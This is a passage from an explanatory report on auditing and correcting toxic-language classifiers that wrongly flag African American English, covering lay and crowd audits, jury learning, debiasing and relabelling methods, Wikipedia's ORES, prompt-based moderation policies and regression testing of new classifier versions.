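Next, 84 crowdworkers checked the reports. On average, 80% said they could understand why the reporter found the images harmful. This figure measures how clear the reports were, not how many crowdworkers agreed with them. When crowdworkers didn't understand a report, the usual reason was unclear writing. But in a few cases, the whole research team understood the harm and most of the crowdworkers did not. The researchers suspect that the people who wrote these reports belonged to marginalised groups with few members among the crowdworkers. A company that discarded every report most checkers didn't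 understand would have lost these reports.

Ten industry practitioners then reviewed the reports and the crowdworkers' verdicts. They found the explanations of who was harmed and why especially useful, and one said the identity box would add credibility without collecting detailed personal data. Several would prioritize problems that surprised other users, and one of them reasoned that surprise predicts how people would react on social media. That could disadvantage dialect speakers, because the loss of their posts may not surprise anyone. The practitioners were also only imagining how they would use the reports, which did not concern their own products.

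The study tested WeAudit only on an image generator, so its lessons for text classifiers are inferred. The form and the side-by-side comparisons would probably work for both. Having crowdworkers check reports is less likely to work for text, because anyone can look at an image, but only people who read Twi can check a report about a post in Twi.

### What happens inside a company

A clear report can still fail for reasons unrelated to its quality. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies for *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*. All had involved users in testing AI systems, and several had trouble combining the results. One explained that in ordinary labelling work, a company would drop a person who always contradicts everyone else. In an audit, however, that person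 may be the only one who recognises the problem.

Managers also wanted numbers. When one practitioner could offer only "a complex story", and not the percentage of users affected, a product manager called this "distracting and counterproductive". The same practitioner described a vicious cycle in which data scientists wanted large-scale evidence before approving a study of a marginalised group, but the evidence was missing because nobody had studied the group. Counts from 40 contrast pairs can help because a small community can produce them without thousands of users.

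Who sends a report can also affect its priority. One practitioner said that the business team would put a complaint from a major research institute ahead of one from a single user at a community college, and called this "yelling power". Half of the practitioners worried about publicity. At one company, users had looked for the worst output they could find and turned it into a story for social media without reporting it.

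Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from computer security, where researchers report a flaw privately and publish it if the company doesn't fix it by a deadline. A lay group could likewise send the company its report with a planned publication date. This gives the company time to respond and the group some leverage if it doesn't.

### Auditing together in public

Some audits start in public and without a plan, when people notice a harmful pattern while using a system and investigate it. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) uses its title as the term for this practice and describes four phases: someone notices a problem, others hear about it, people propose and test explanations, and ideally the company responds. Not every case goes through all four.

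In 2020, a PhD student noticed that Twitter's image-cropping tool cut his Black colleague out of a picture of the two of them, even when he changed the order of the faces. Other users uploaded images with Barack Obama at one end and the white senator Mitch McConnell at the other, then swapped them to rule out an effect of position. The tool kept cropping to McConnell. Twitter stopped using it in 2021.

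Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, collected 17,984 tweets about this case and three others. In these tweets, users proposed explanations, supplied evidence, spread the word, gave background or expressed outrage. Spreading the word and expressing outrage seemed especially important for getting a response. At least three of the four cases led to some kind of change, but the researchers chose high-profile cases, so this is little evidence of how often public audits succeed. A community with few followers may get no answer even if its evidence is equally good.

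Moderation is also harder to audit this way. Anyone could repeat the cropping test with a new picture, but other users can't test a deleted post unless someone saved its text.

### Missing volunteers and hostile ones

Volunteers tend to notice some kinds of harm more than others. Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, asked people to judge AI systems used by governments, such as one that ranks applicants for public housing. The paper reports 110 participants, though its demographics section counts 130. While 81.5% of participants named at least one group that the researchers considered at risk, on average they named only 52% of the expected groups. They usually named race or ethnicity where it was relevant, but named age only 43% of the time and parental status 29%. The researchers chose the expected groups themselves, so a mismatch isn't always a mistake. In the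 WeAudit study, too, race and gender made up 69% of the labels for affected groups. A lack of reports about a group may therefore mean only that nobody checked for problems affecting it.

Jackson and colleagues' participants were mostly young and educated, and only 3.8% were immigrants or refugees. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research, so the study left out anyone who doesn't speak English or use such sites. They also removed people who incorrectly answered either of two questions about AI bias. An audit of moderation in several languages that recruited and screened participants this way would lose many of the people most needed for it. A call for volunteers on the platform misses anyone who left after losing posts or suffering abuse.

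Auditors can reach some of these people by working through community organisations, communicating in people's own language and paying them. Paying by the hour is fairer than paying per report, because the WeAudit students tried about five sets of descriptions for every report they submitted. Hourly pay also makes it easier for people to take breaks from reading abuse, which can harm those it targets.

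Organised groups may send hundreds of reports at once. Coordination alone is no reason to ignore them, since people who audit in public also coordinate. A developer can merge identical claims and test each on new cases, which will expose false claims about what the classifier does. False claims about what a community finds offensive are harder to catch, because running the classifier again wouldn't reveal them. Suppose 40 members of a community judge a reclaimed word, and 30 of them call it harmless. If 60 hostile outsiders pose as members and all call it harmful, the share calling it harmless falls from 75% to 30%. Recruiting judges through several organisations that know their members would make such impersonation harder.

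### A classifier error or a disagreement?

Once a developer has reproduced a result, it helps to ask speakers of the dialect separately what the text means and whether it breaks the rule. If they all read "I saw his ass yesterday" as "I saw him yesterday", and the rule forbids only insults, the flag is an error. But they might agree that a joke uses a slur affectionately and still disagree about whether a public forum should allow it. The platform then has to decide what its rule is before anyone can say whether the classifier made an error.

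Such disagreements are common. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Deepak Kumar and others had 17,280 people in the United States rate 20 comments each. Five people rated each comment, and 85% of the comments drew some disagreement. The researchers chose many borderline comments, so the share would be lower for ordinary posts.

Holding other factors constant, LGBTQ+ people had 1.64 times the odds of rating a comment toxic. If a non-LGBTQ+ person had a 40% chance of rating a comment toxic, a similar LGBTQ+ person would have about a 52% chance. The odds were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important, but lower for people who regularly saw others attacked online, perhaps because they had got used to such attacks. Experience of abuse can therefore make people either stricter or more lenient.

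### A threshold for each person or group

One response is to let people choose their own threshold. Kumar's team looked for the thresholds on Perspective's scores that best matched which comments people wanted to see online. They tried one threshold for everyone, one for each demographic group, and one for each person.

| Thresholds set by | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One for everyone | 37% |
| Age | 44% |
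| Importance of religion | 41% |
| Gender | 40% |
| Being a parent | 39% |
| Politics | 37% |
| LGBTQ+ identity | 37% |
| Race | 36% |
| Individual person | 68% |

The researchers describe the rise from 37% to 68% as an 86% improvement. Setting thresholds by group helped much less, and setting them by race did slightly worse than using a single threshold for everyone. Someone's race or sexuality is evidently a poor guide to which threshold would suit them.

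The 86% probably makes personal thresholds look better than they are. Either flagging every comment or flagging none is always right at least half the time, so 37% is a very low starting point. It is that low because the team chose thresholds by F1, which gives no credit for correctly leaving a comment alone. Personal thresholds beat the better of flagging everything and flagging nothing by at most 18 percentage points. The team also seems to have chosen and tested each person's threshold on the same 20 comments, which would make it look more accurate than it would be on new ones.

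A personal threshold also doesn't change how a classifier ranks comments. Perspective once scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 0.95. To keep seeing such sentences, an AAE speaker would need a threshold above 0.95, which would let through nearly all abuse too. Personal thresholds suit people who want more or less filtering overall, but they don't correct a bias against a dialect.

### Jury learning

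Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed a method that can change the order. Like IndieLabel, it works with individual annotators' ratings instead of majority labels, and it lets someone choose whose opinions count:

1. Collect each annotator's ratings, along with facts such as gender, race and politics.
2. Train a model to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. It uses the text, the annotator's earlier ratings and the groups the annotator belongs to.
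3. Choose a jury by deciding what kind of annotator should fill each of, say, 12 seats.
4. For each new comment, fill the seats at random with annotators who fit, predict their ratings from 0 to 4, and take the average.
5. Repeat this with many juries of the same make-up and take the median of their averages. If it is above 1, label the comment toxic.

Suppose the model predicts an average rating of 0.3 from Black annotators and 1.5 from everyone else. A jury with six Black members averages 0.9, so the comment passes. With four, the average is 1.1 and the comment counts as toxic. The program can search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict (here, reassigning two seats). It also reports how many of the sampled juries reached each verdict.

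Gordon's team used ratings collected by Kumar's team and made predictions that were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier, which predicts the same score for every annotator. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. Gordon's team then asked 18 online moderators to design juries and could analyse the choices of 16. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that among the original annotators, and 14% of the classifications differed from those of a standard classifier. Some of these differences may come from using another kind of model, and they are not necessarily improvements.

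The jurors' votes are also predicted, so someone who rated 20 comments may be counted as voting on millions they never saw, with no chance to explain their view. The collection records annotators' race but not their dialect, so nobody could reserve jury seats for AAE speakers. As with IndieLabel, the method can't represent a view that none of the annotators hold.

### Whose judgement should decide?

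Members of the affected community are the most likely to understand a post, but a majority vote gives them almost no influence. If a community makes up 5% of annotators and five people chosen at random label each post, its members form a majority on only about one post in 860. This is a good reason to ask them directly, but it is difficult to decide which community is affected. A joke in AAE about women concerns both AAE speakers and women, and Black women may belong to both groups without agreeing with one another. Whoever picks the representatives can therefore influence the answer.

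A single rule for everyone avoids that choice. People can read it before they post, moderators can point to it when they explain their decisions, and nobody has to reveal their race or sexuality to get fair treatment. But someone still has to interpret the rule. If most annotators hear a friendly AAE phrase as an insult, a rule against insults will penalize AAE speakers more than others, even though its wording is the same for everyone.

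The third option is to store every judgement and show moderators how opinions divide. This keeps minority views from being lost in an average and lets the platform reconsider later. But the platform must still decide whether to delete the post or leave it up, and Gordon and colleagues point out that knowing how many people object is of limited use without knowing who they are and why they object. Detailed records of who said what could also expose the annotators.

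These positions are easier to reconcile if each applies to a different question. Speakers of a dialect should decide what a text in that dialect means, and the people it targets should have a strong say in how harmful it is. The platform should then write one public rule, take responsibility for it, and keep the individual judgements in case the rule turns out to be wrong.

For the report about "his ass", the developer would have the new pairs tested and, if the tests confirmed the claim, treat the flags as errors to correct. A report about a slur that divides the community it targets should go to the people who write the rules, along with the judgements from both sides. In either case, the company should tell the lay auditor what it decided, who decided it and why.

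## Correcting and retraining the classifier after an audit

A company that accepts an audit's finding has to change the classifier without making something else worse. The developers confirm the finding, trace its likely cause, choose a remedy, and retrain or reconfigure the system. They then test it on texts that were not used in training, release it under a new version number, and have it audited again.

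The invented comment filter 3.1, which AAE speakers reported for flagging harmless sentences with "his ass", can serve as an example.

### Confirming the finding and tracing its cause

As the report proposed, the developers have other speakers write 20 new pairs. The filter flags 16 of the 20 "his ass" sentences and none of the "him" sentences, so the claim holds. They then test the filter on real posts that speakers have sorted and judged. It flags 180 of 1,000 harmless AAE posts (18%) and 60 of 1,000 harmless SAE posts (6%). It also misses 100 of 500 abusive posts aimed at AAE speakers (20%).

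The apparent cause of a real gap in error rates between groups can be wrong. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people, but at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the test used the same sentences for every group, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the model's 13 false flags on statements about Black people were on reclaimed slurs, which the test set included for only some groups. A developer who blamed the word "Black" might have added harmless sentences containing it to the training data and left most of the errors uncorrected.

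For the comment filter, the developers search the training data and find 400 posts with "his ass". Annotators had labelled 340 of them insults, but two AAE speakers reread those 340 and agree that 230 are harmless. Wrong labels are therefore the likely cause. Other findings would have pointed to other remedies:

| What the developers find | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|
| Speakers reject many of the training labels | Relabel the posts |
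| The labels are right, but harmless uses are rare | Add harmless examples |
| The filter ranks posts in the dialect well, but scores them all too high | Adjust the scores or threshold |
| The written rule forbids the harmless use | Rewrite the rule |

### Why automatic debiasing did little for AAE

Relabelling is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to remove bias automatically. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared several of these methods with relabelling. They removed spam from the Founta tweets, combined the "hateful" and "abusive" labels into "toxic", and trained a classifier based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT.

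One method trains two models together. The first predicts toxicity using only a suspected shortcut, in this case the estimated dialect of each tweet. The second is trained on the whole text and learns mainly what the first cannot explain. The developers then discard the first model.

Other methods filter the training data. AFLite removes tweets that simple classifiers label correctly, since these may contain shortcuts. DataMaps sorts tweets by how confidently a model predicts their labels during training, so developers can keep only the hard ones. Zhou and colleagues kept a third of the data with each method and trained another classifier on a random third for comparison.

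| Training data or method | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | Black authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Dialect shortcut removed | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Random third | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% |
| AFLite | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% |
| Hard third | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| AAE tweets relabelled | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

The last two columns come from unlabelled tweets by people who had reported their race, so part of the gap could reflect differences in what the groups wrote.

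Removing the dialect shortcut lowered the false positive rate for AAE by less than one percentage point and narrowed the gap between Black and white authors from 5.4 points to 5.1. Removing two thirds of the data at random narrowed the gap by about as much. Training on the hard tweets lowered the false positive rate for AAE more, but left the gap between authors at 5.3 points.

These methods are meant to stop a model from using shortcuts to predict labels, but they do not change the labels themselves. If annotators marked a friendly AAE tweet as toxic, a model that ignores dialect still learns to flag it. The shortcut method reduced false flags on tweets with swear words from 64.7% to 43.7%, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%.

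### What relabelling achieved

To correct the labels, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3 four example translations and had it reword AAE tweets in the English typical of white Americans. In one tweet, GPT-3 changed "don't be mad if I forget about yo ass" to "don't be mad if I forget about you". If a classifier then classified the new version as harmless, the researchers relabelled the original as harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets that had been labelled toxic, or 12%. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84%.

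Relabelling produced the lowest false positive rate for AAE and the smallest gap between authors, 3.7 points. The classifier's F1 score fell slightly, from 92.3 to 91.6. But the test labels contain the same bias as the training labels, so correctly passing a harmless AAE tweet can lower the score. A company that accepts a new version only if it scores higher could therefore reject a fairer one.

Zhou and colleagues strongly caution against using this automatic method in practice, because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE and might make a translation more or less toxic than the original. They recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts as annotators. Human relabelling could work better, but their experiment did not test it. If three speakers each read all 8,260 tweets at 100 an hour, the work would take about 250 hours in total, which a large company could easily pay for.

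Adding harmless examples takes less work, and it helped in Dixon and colleagues' experiment with identity words. But adding examples of only one kind can cause new errors, as Ribeiro and Lundberg found with statements about immigration. The developers of the comment filter therefore also need to add insults that contain "his ass", such as "his ass stupid".

### Hiding the dialect from the classifier

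Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried to make a classifier unable to detect AAE. Their method, adversarial training, uses three programs. An encoder, H, turns a text *x* into a list of numbers. From those numbers, a classifier, C, predicts the label *y* (such as "abusive"), and an adversary, D, predicts the dialect *z* (1 for AAE and 0 for anything else). The researchers first trained H and C in the ordinary way, then alternated between two steps:

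1. Adjust D to minimise the average of *L(D(H(x)), z)*.
2. Adjust H and C to minimise the average of *α × L(C(H(x)), y) + (1 − α) × L(D(H(x)), 0.5)*.

*L* is the loss, a number that grows as a prediction moves away from its target. The first step makes the adversary better at recognising AAE. The second changes the encoder's numbers so that the adversary outputs 0.5, which is no better than a guess, while C is still trained to predict the label. With a common loss function, the second term's loss is 1.20 when the adversary outputs 0.9 and reaches its minimum, 0.69, when the output is 0.5. The researchers set *α* to 0.05, which puts 95% of the weight on hiding the dialect.

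When the researchers trained on the Founta tweets, the share of harmless AAE tweets marked abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and overall accuracy fell by about one point. When they trained on the Davidson tweets, the share rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. That increase amounts to about two tweets, because annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in that test set toxic, leaving only 49 harmless ones. But the method also failed to help on a separate sample of 20,000 AAE tweets that the researchers assumed were harmless, where the rate went from 23.7% to 24.3%. The small test set can't explain that result. The method more likely failed because the training data contained almost no AAE tweets labelled harmless for the classifier to learn from.

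The encoder also never hid the dialect completely. The adversary's accuracy at detecting AAE fell by at most about 10 points, and pushing it lower eventually made the classifier much worse at finding hate speech. Hiding the dialect completely might not even be desirable, because a reader who can't tell that a sentence is in AAE has less reason to read "his ass" as "him".

### A second classifier for AAE

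Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) instead used dialect explicitly in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*. A general classifier judges every tweet. If it flags a tweet and Blodgett and colleagues' model scores that tweet at 0.6 or more for African American English (AAE), a second classifier makes the final decision. The researchers trained the second classifier on unlabelled AAE tweets, then on the labelled AAE tweets in the hate speech collections.

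On the Founta tweets, the false positive rate for AAE fell from 22.9% to 18.3%, averaged over ten training runs. The test set contained only about 17 harmless AAE tweets, so the improvement was less than one tweet per run. On a larger collection labelled for hate, the false positive rate for AAE fell from 3.5% to 0.8%, but the miss rate rose from 52% to 80%. The design favours this trade-off because the second classifier can only cancel flags.

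Halevy and colleagues read the AAE tweets that their system got wrong in one run. They attributed 6 of the 17 errors to mistakes in the original labels, so the system had classified some of these tweets correctly. But three others were abusive tweets that the dialect model had mistaken for AAE. Two of these attacked Black people, and the general classifier had flagged both before the second classifier let them through. The researchers suspect that the second classifier was trained on few examples of such abuse.

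Guessing the author's identity has not clearly helped either. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) had a language model estimate from tweets and profiles how likely each author was to be LGBTQ+, then used the estimates to detect reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish. The system did about as well as a strong BERT classifier that didn't use them, which hardly justifies guessing people's sexuality.

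### A separate threshold for a dialect

The quickest fix is to raise the threshold for AAE posts without retraining the classifier. Suppose the developers of filter 3.1 raise it from 0.7 to 0.9 for posts that a dialect model sorts as AAE. The filter then wrongly flags 7% of harmless AAE posts, down from 18%. But some abuse aimed at AAE speakers is also written in AAE, or in an imitation of it, so the filter now misses 36% of the abuse aimed at these speakers, up from 20%.

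The threshold also depends on a dialect model that is unreliable for short posts. People could add a few AAE spellings to an insult to get more lenient treatment. If the model factors in where an author lives, the same sentence could be left up for one author and removed for another. Sabadin and colleagues warn of the opposite problem in languages with little training data, where making a system more sensitive can silence more ordinary speech.

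Setting separate thresholds by dialect also carries legal risks, because dialect is close enough to race to invite a challenge. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race in employment tests. That rule does not cover comment filters, but it shows that good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. In the EU, data protection law restricts the processing of data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, which could include dialect estimates linked to users. Supporters of separate thresholds can argue that a single threshold already treats dialects unequally in practice, but a company would need legal advice before relying on that argument. Better labels would avoid much of the problem.

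### Retraining on cases that fool the model

A company can also look for new errors continuously. In *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), 20 trained annotators wrote texts meant to fool a hate speech classifier, some hateful and some harmless. Other annotators checked the labels, the researchers retrained the classifier on the new texts, and the annotators tried to fool the new version. After four rounds, the collection contained 41,255 texts. In the last three rounds, half of the new texts were small edits that reversed the correct label, for example by replacing "black people" with "the local council" in an attack.

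The share of attempts that fooled the classifier fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three. The annotators were also getting better at fooling it, so these figures may understate the improvement. Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% to 95%.

The second version caught 91% of HateCheck's hateful cases but passed only 67% of the harmless ones, fewer than the first version had. This drop is a regression, an error that a change introduces or makes worse, and anyone who checked only the hateful cases would have missed it. The final version correctly classified 95% of the hateful cases and 93% of the harmless ones.

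The overall 95% probably overstates the classifier's performance. In the second round, the researchers gave annotators a list of known weaknesses to exploit, many of which HateCheck also tests, and 21 of the new texts were almost identical to HateCheck sentences. The classifier had also learned some of the annotators' habits, since it did much worse on texts by people whose writing was not in the training data. The researchers therefore took about half of each test set from such people. They also banned fill-in templates, which the classifier learned too easily.

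The work took four months, and the annotators earned £16 an hour. It did not test AAE, but speakers of a dialect could use the same method on a smaller scale.

### How Wikipedia's editors corrected ORES

Ordinary users can also report a classifier's errors. Halfaker and Geiger (2019) describe ORES, a service that scores Wikipedia edits for probable damage. After it launched on the Italian Wikipedia, a volunteer set up a page where editors could report false positives. Within hours, editors had begun sorting the reports by theme, and one theme was corrections to the verb "to have". The Italian for "has" is "ha", which ORES treated as laughter because English-speaking vandals often write it. The developers removed "ha" from the Italian list of informal words, kept "hahaha" and released a new model. Halfaker and Geiger report clear improvements but no error rates.

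Other users complained that ORES was biased against people who edit without an account. The developers tested this with contrast pairs in which only the author changed, rescoring the same edits as though someone without an account had made each one. One type of model then flagged nearly every edit as damaging, while another still separated good edits from damaging ones, so the developers knew which type to avoid.

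Sometimes the right response is to change the threshold rather than retrain the classifier. On the Spanish Wikipedia, a volunteer's program called PatruBOT automatically undid any edit that the classifier ORES scored above a threshold. Editors asked why ORES was scoring their work badly, but the volunteer had set the threshold too low. Editors reviewed the program's mistakes together and agreed that it should stop, and an administrator blocked it. A later program does the same job with a higher threshold.

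On the Basque Wikipedia, an editor noticed that a model for rating articles gave too much weight to category links. The developers removed that feature and retrained the model. Its test results got slightly worse, but editors said its ratings matched their own judgement better.

ORES publishes its code and data, and its users can stop a program that misuses it. Users of a commercial platform usually cannot inspect the classifier's code and data or stop a program that misuses it, so they depend on the company to act on their reports.

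### Rewriting the policy instead

When a language model moderates posts, a moderator can correct it by adding a sentence to its instructions. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes two kinds of prompt, one with only the policy and one that also includes examples of forbidden and permitted posts. A moderator could add that "his ass" can mean "him" in AAE, and include two harmless examples and one insult.

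Correcting and retraining a classifier takes no programming, but it is harder than it looks. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024), 37 people with no programming experience built filters for YouTube comments about gun control. Each person first created a personal test set by labelling 100 comments as "keep" or "remove". They then spent 15 minutes on each of three methods: labelling examples, writing keyword rules, and describing unwanted comments to GPT-4.

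The prompts caught about 21 percentage points more of the unwanted comments than labelling did, and 23 more than rules. Their F1 scores were also higher and on average reached 95% of their peak within five minutes. But precision, the share of removed comments that people wanted removed, then stopped improving. Participants tended to add new kinds of unwanted comment instead of making existing descriptions more exact. One prompt removed "Jessica is the best", and the participant who wrote it couldn't work out why. Prompting is therefore a quick way to catch more abuse, but the study gives less reason to expect it to correct over-flagging. Most participants were university students filtering comments to their own taste, whereas a platform's policy has to work for everyone.

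Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether better instructions help with reclaimed slurs. They used 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and judged by at least five members of the community concerned. When they added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation to the hate speech policy for ShieldGemma, a Google guard model, its F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the change also lowered the scores the model gave to derogatory uses, by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed uses, so it may let more real abuse through.

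The researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt for the general-purpose models. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 improved, while Llama 3 and WildChat got worse. Two other guard models, LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard, returned only fixed kinds of verdict, and the researchers could not steer them with added definitions. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use. Most of these models are no longer current, so a newer one might follow the same instructions better.

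The definitions also changed the models' explanations. Words from the definition of reclaimed use appeared even in explanations of why a post was derogatory. A moderator who sees the new policy's wording in an explanation could wrongly conclude that the model now applies the policy correctly, so the verdicts have to be tested separately.

Even small edits to a policy's wording need testing. *Case as Judge* (2026) notes that they can change decisions about the same posts. It proposes storing past cases and classifying each new post by a vote among the stored cases similar enough to it. A moderator then makes corrections by relabeling stored cases, without changing the models. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) likewise concludes that policy prompts are not stable enough on their own and need robust evaluation.

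### Fine-tuning and steering for dialect

Two studies from 2026 tried to reduce dialect bias in language models directly, though neither tested moderation. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* describes fine-tuning a model (training it further) to rate the AAE and SAE versions of a tweet identically on 12 traits. The paper reports that this worked for only a few traits, including stupidity and incoherence.

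*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that six models tended to continue AAE text in Standard American English. The researchers located the layers most responsible and shifted the models' internal numbers towards AAE as they ran, without retraining. This improved the match with the dialect about twice as much as the best of the alternatives, which included prompting and a common form of fine-tuning. The method requires access to a model's internals, so customers of a commercial service couldn't use it. A model that writes AAE better also might not judge it more fairly.

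### Testing the new version

People who build applications with language models said in interviews for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2025) that they judged most prompt changes by trying a few examples and going with "more of a gut feeling". The paper presents a tool that makes this more systematic. It suggests difficult cases, and the user marks the wrong answers and explains why they are wrong. The tool then generates three similar cases to check whether the reason applies more widely, and proposes a change to the prompt. It saves every case and shows the old and new prompts' answers side by side. In a study with 16 people, users of the tool wrote more specific instructions and built larger test sets than those using a simpler version. However, a language model judges each new answer first, so speakers of a dialect would still have to check those judgments.

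Rerunning saved cases in this way is called regression testing, and it works for any classifier. Suppose the developers of the comment filter correct the 230 labels, add harmless posts with "his ass" and train a first build of version 3.2. Filter 3.1 got 90 of 600 saved cases wrong, and the new build gets 70 wrong. The totals alone don't show that the new build corrected 45 errors and made 25 new ones. Most of the new errors are insults such as "his ass stupid", which the filter now lets through. The developers therefore add abusive AAE posts and train a second build.

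| Version | Harmless AAE posts flagged | Harmless SAE posts flagged | Abuse aimed at AAE speakers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 18% | 6% | 20% |
| 3.1 with a higher threshold for AAE | 7% | 6% | 36% |
| 3.2, first build | 8% | 6% | 34% |
| 3.2, second build | 10% | 6% | 21% |

Auditors who measured only over-flagging would choose the higher threshold. In a month with 20,000 harmless AAE posts and 500 abusive posts aimed at AAE speakers, the first build would flag 2,000 fewer harmless posts than version 3.1 but miss 70 more abusive ones. The second build would flag 1,600 fewer harmless posts and miss only 5 more abusive ones. The developers should show these numbers to AAE speakers before choosing, since both kinds of error harm them.

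The test is fair only if the new version hasn't trained on the test cases. Suppose the developers put the 40 pairs from the original report into the training data. The second build flags only 1 of those 40 "his ass" sentences, down from 31. On the 20 pairs by other speakers, which the developers kept out of training, it flags 6, down from 16. The second result is the one to publish, because the filter may have memorised the first set. If the developers keep adjusting the filter until it does well on the 20 pairs, those stop being a fair test too, and speakers need to write new ones.

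### Releasing it and auditing again

The company then releases the second build as version 3.2, with a note listing what changed and the error rates before and after. It should also check the threshold, because a score of 0.7 may not mean the same thing in the new version. ORES makes this easier by letting other programs request a threshold that meets a goal, such as catching at least 75% of damaging edits while leaving as few edits as possible for people to review. Wikipedia's software repeats the request whenever the version number changes.

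A good result can also go out of date, because people invent new insults, reclaim old ones and give harmless words new meanings. Developers call this drift. The next audit therefore needs both the saved cases and a fresh sample of posts. Suppose that six months later, version 3.2 gives the same answers on the saved cases but flags 15% of harmless AAE posts in the fresh sample. The filter has not changed, so the developers should look for new words or topics in the posts. If the answers on the saved cases have changed too, someone has altered the system without changing its version number, as Jigsaw sometimes did with Perspective.
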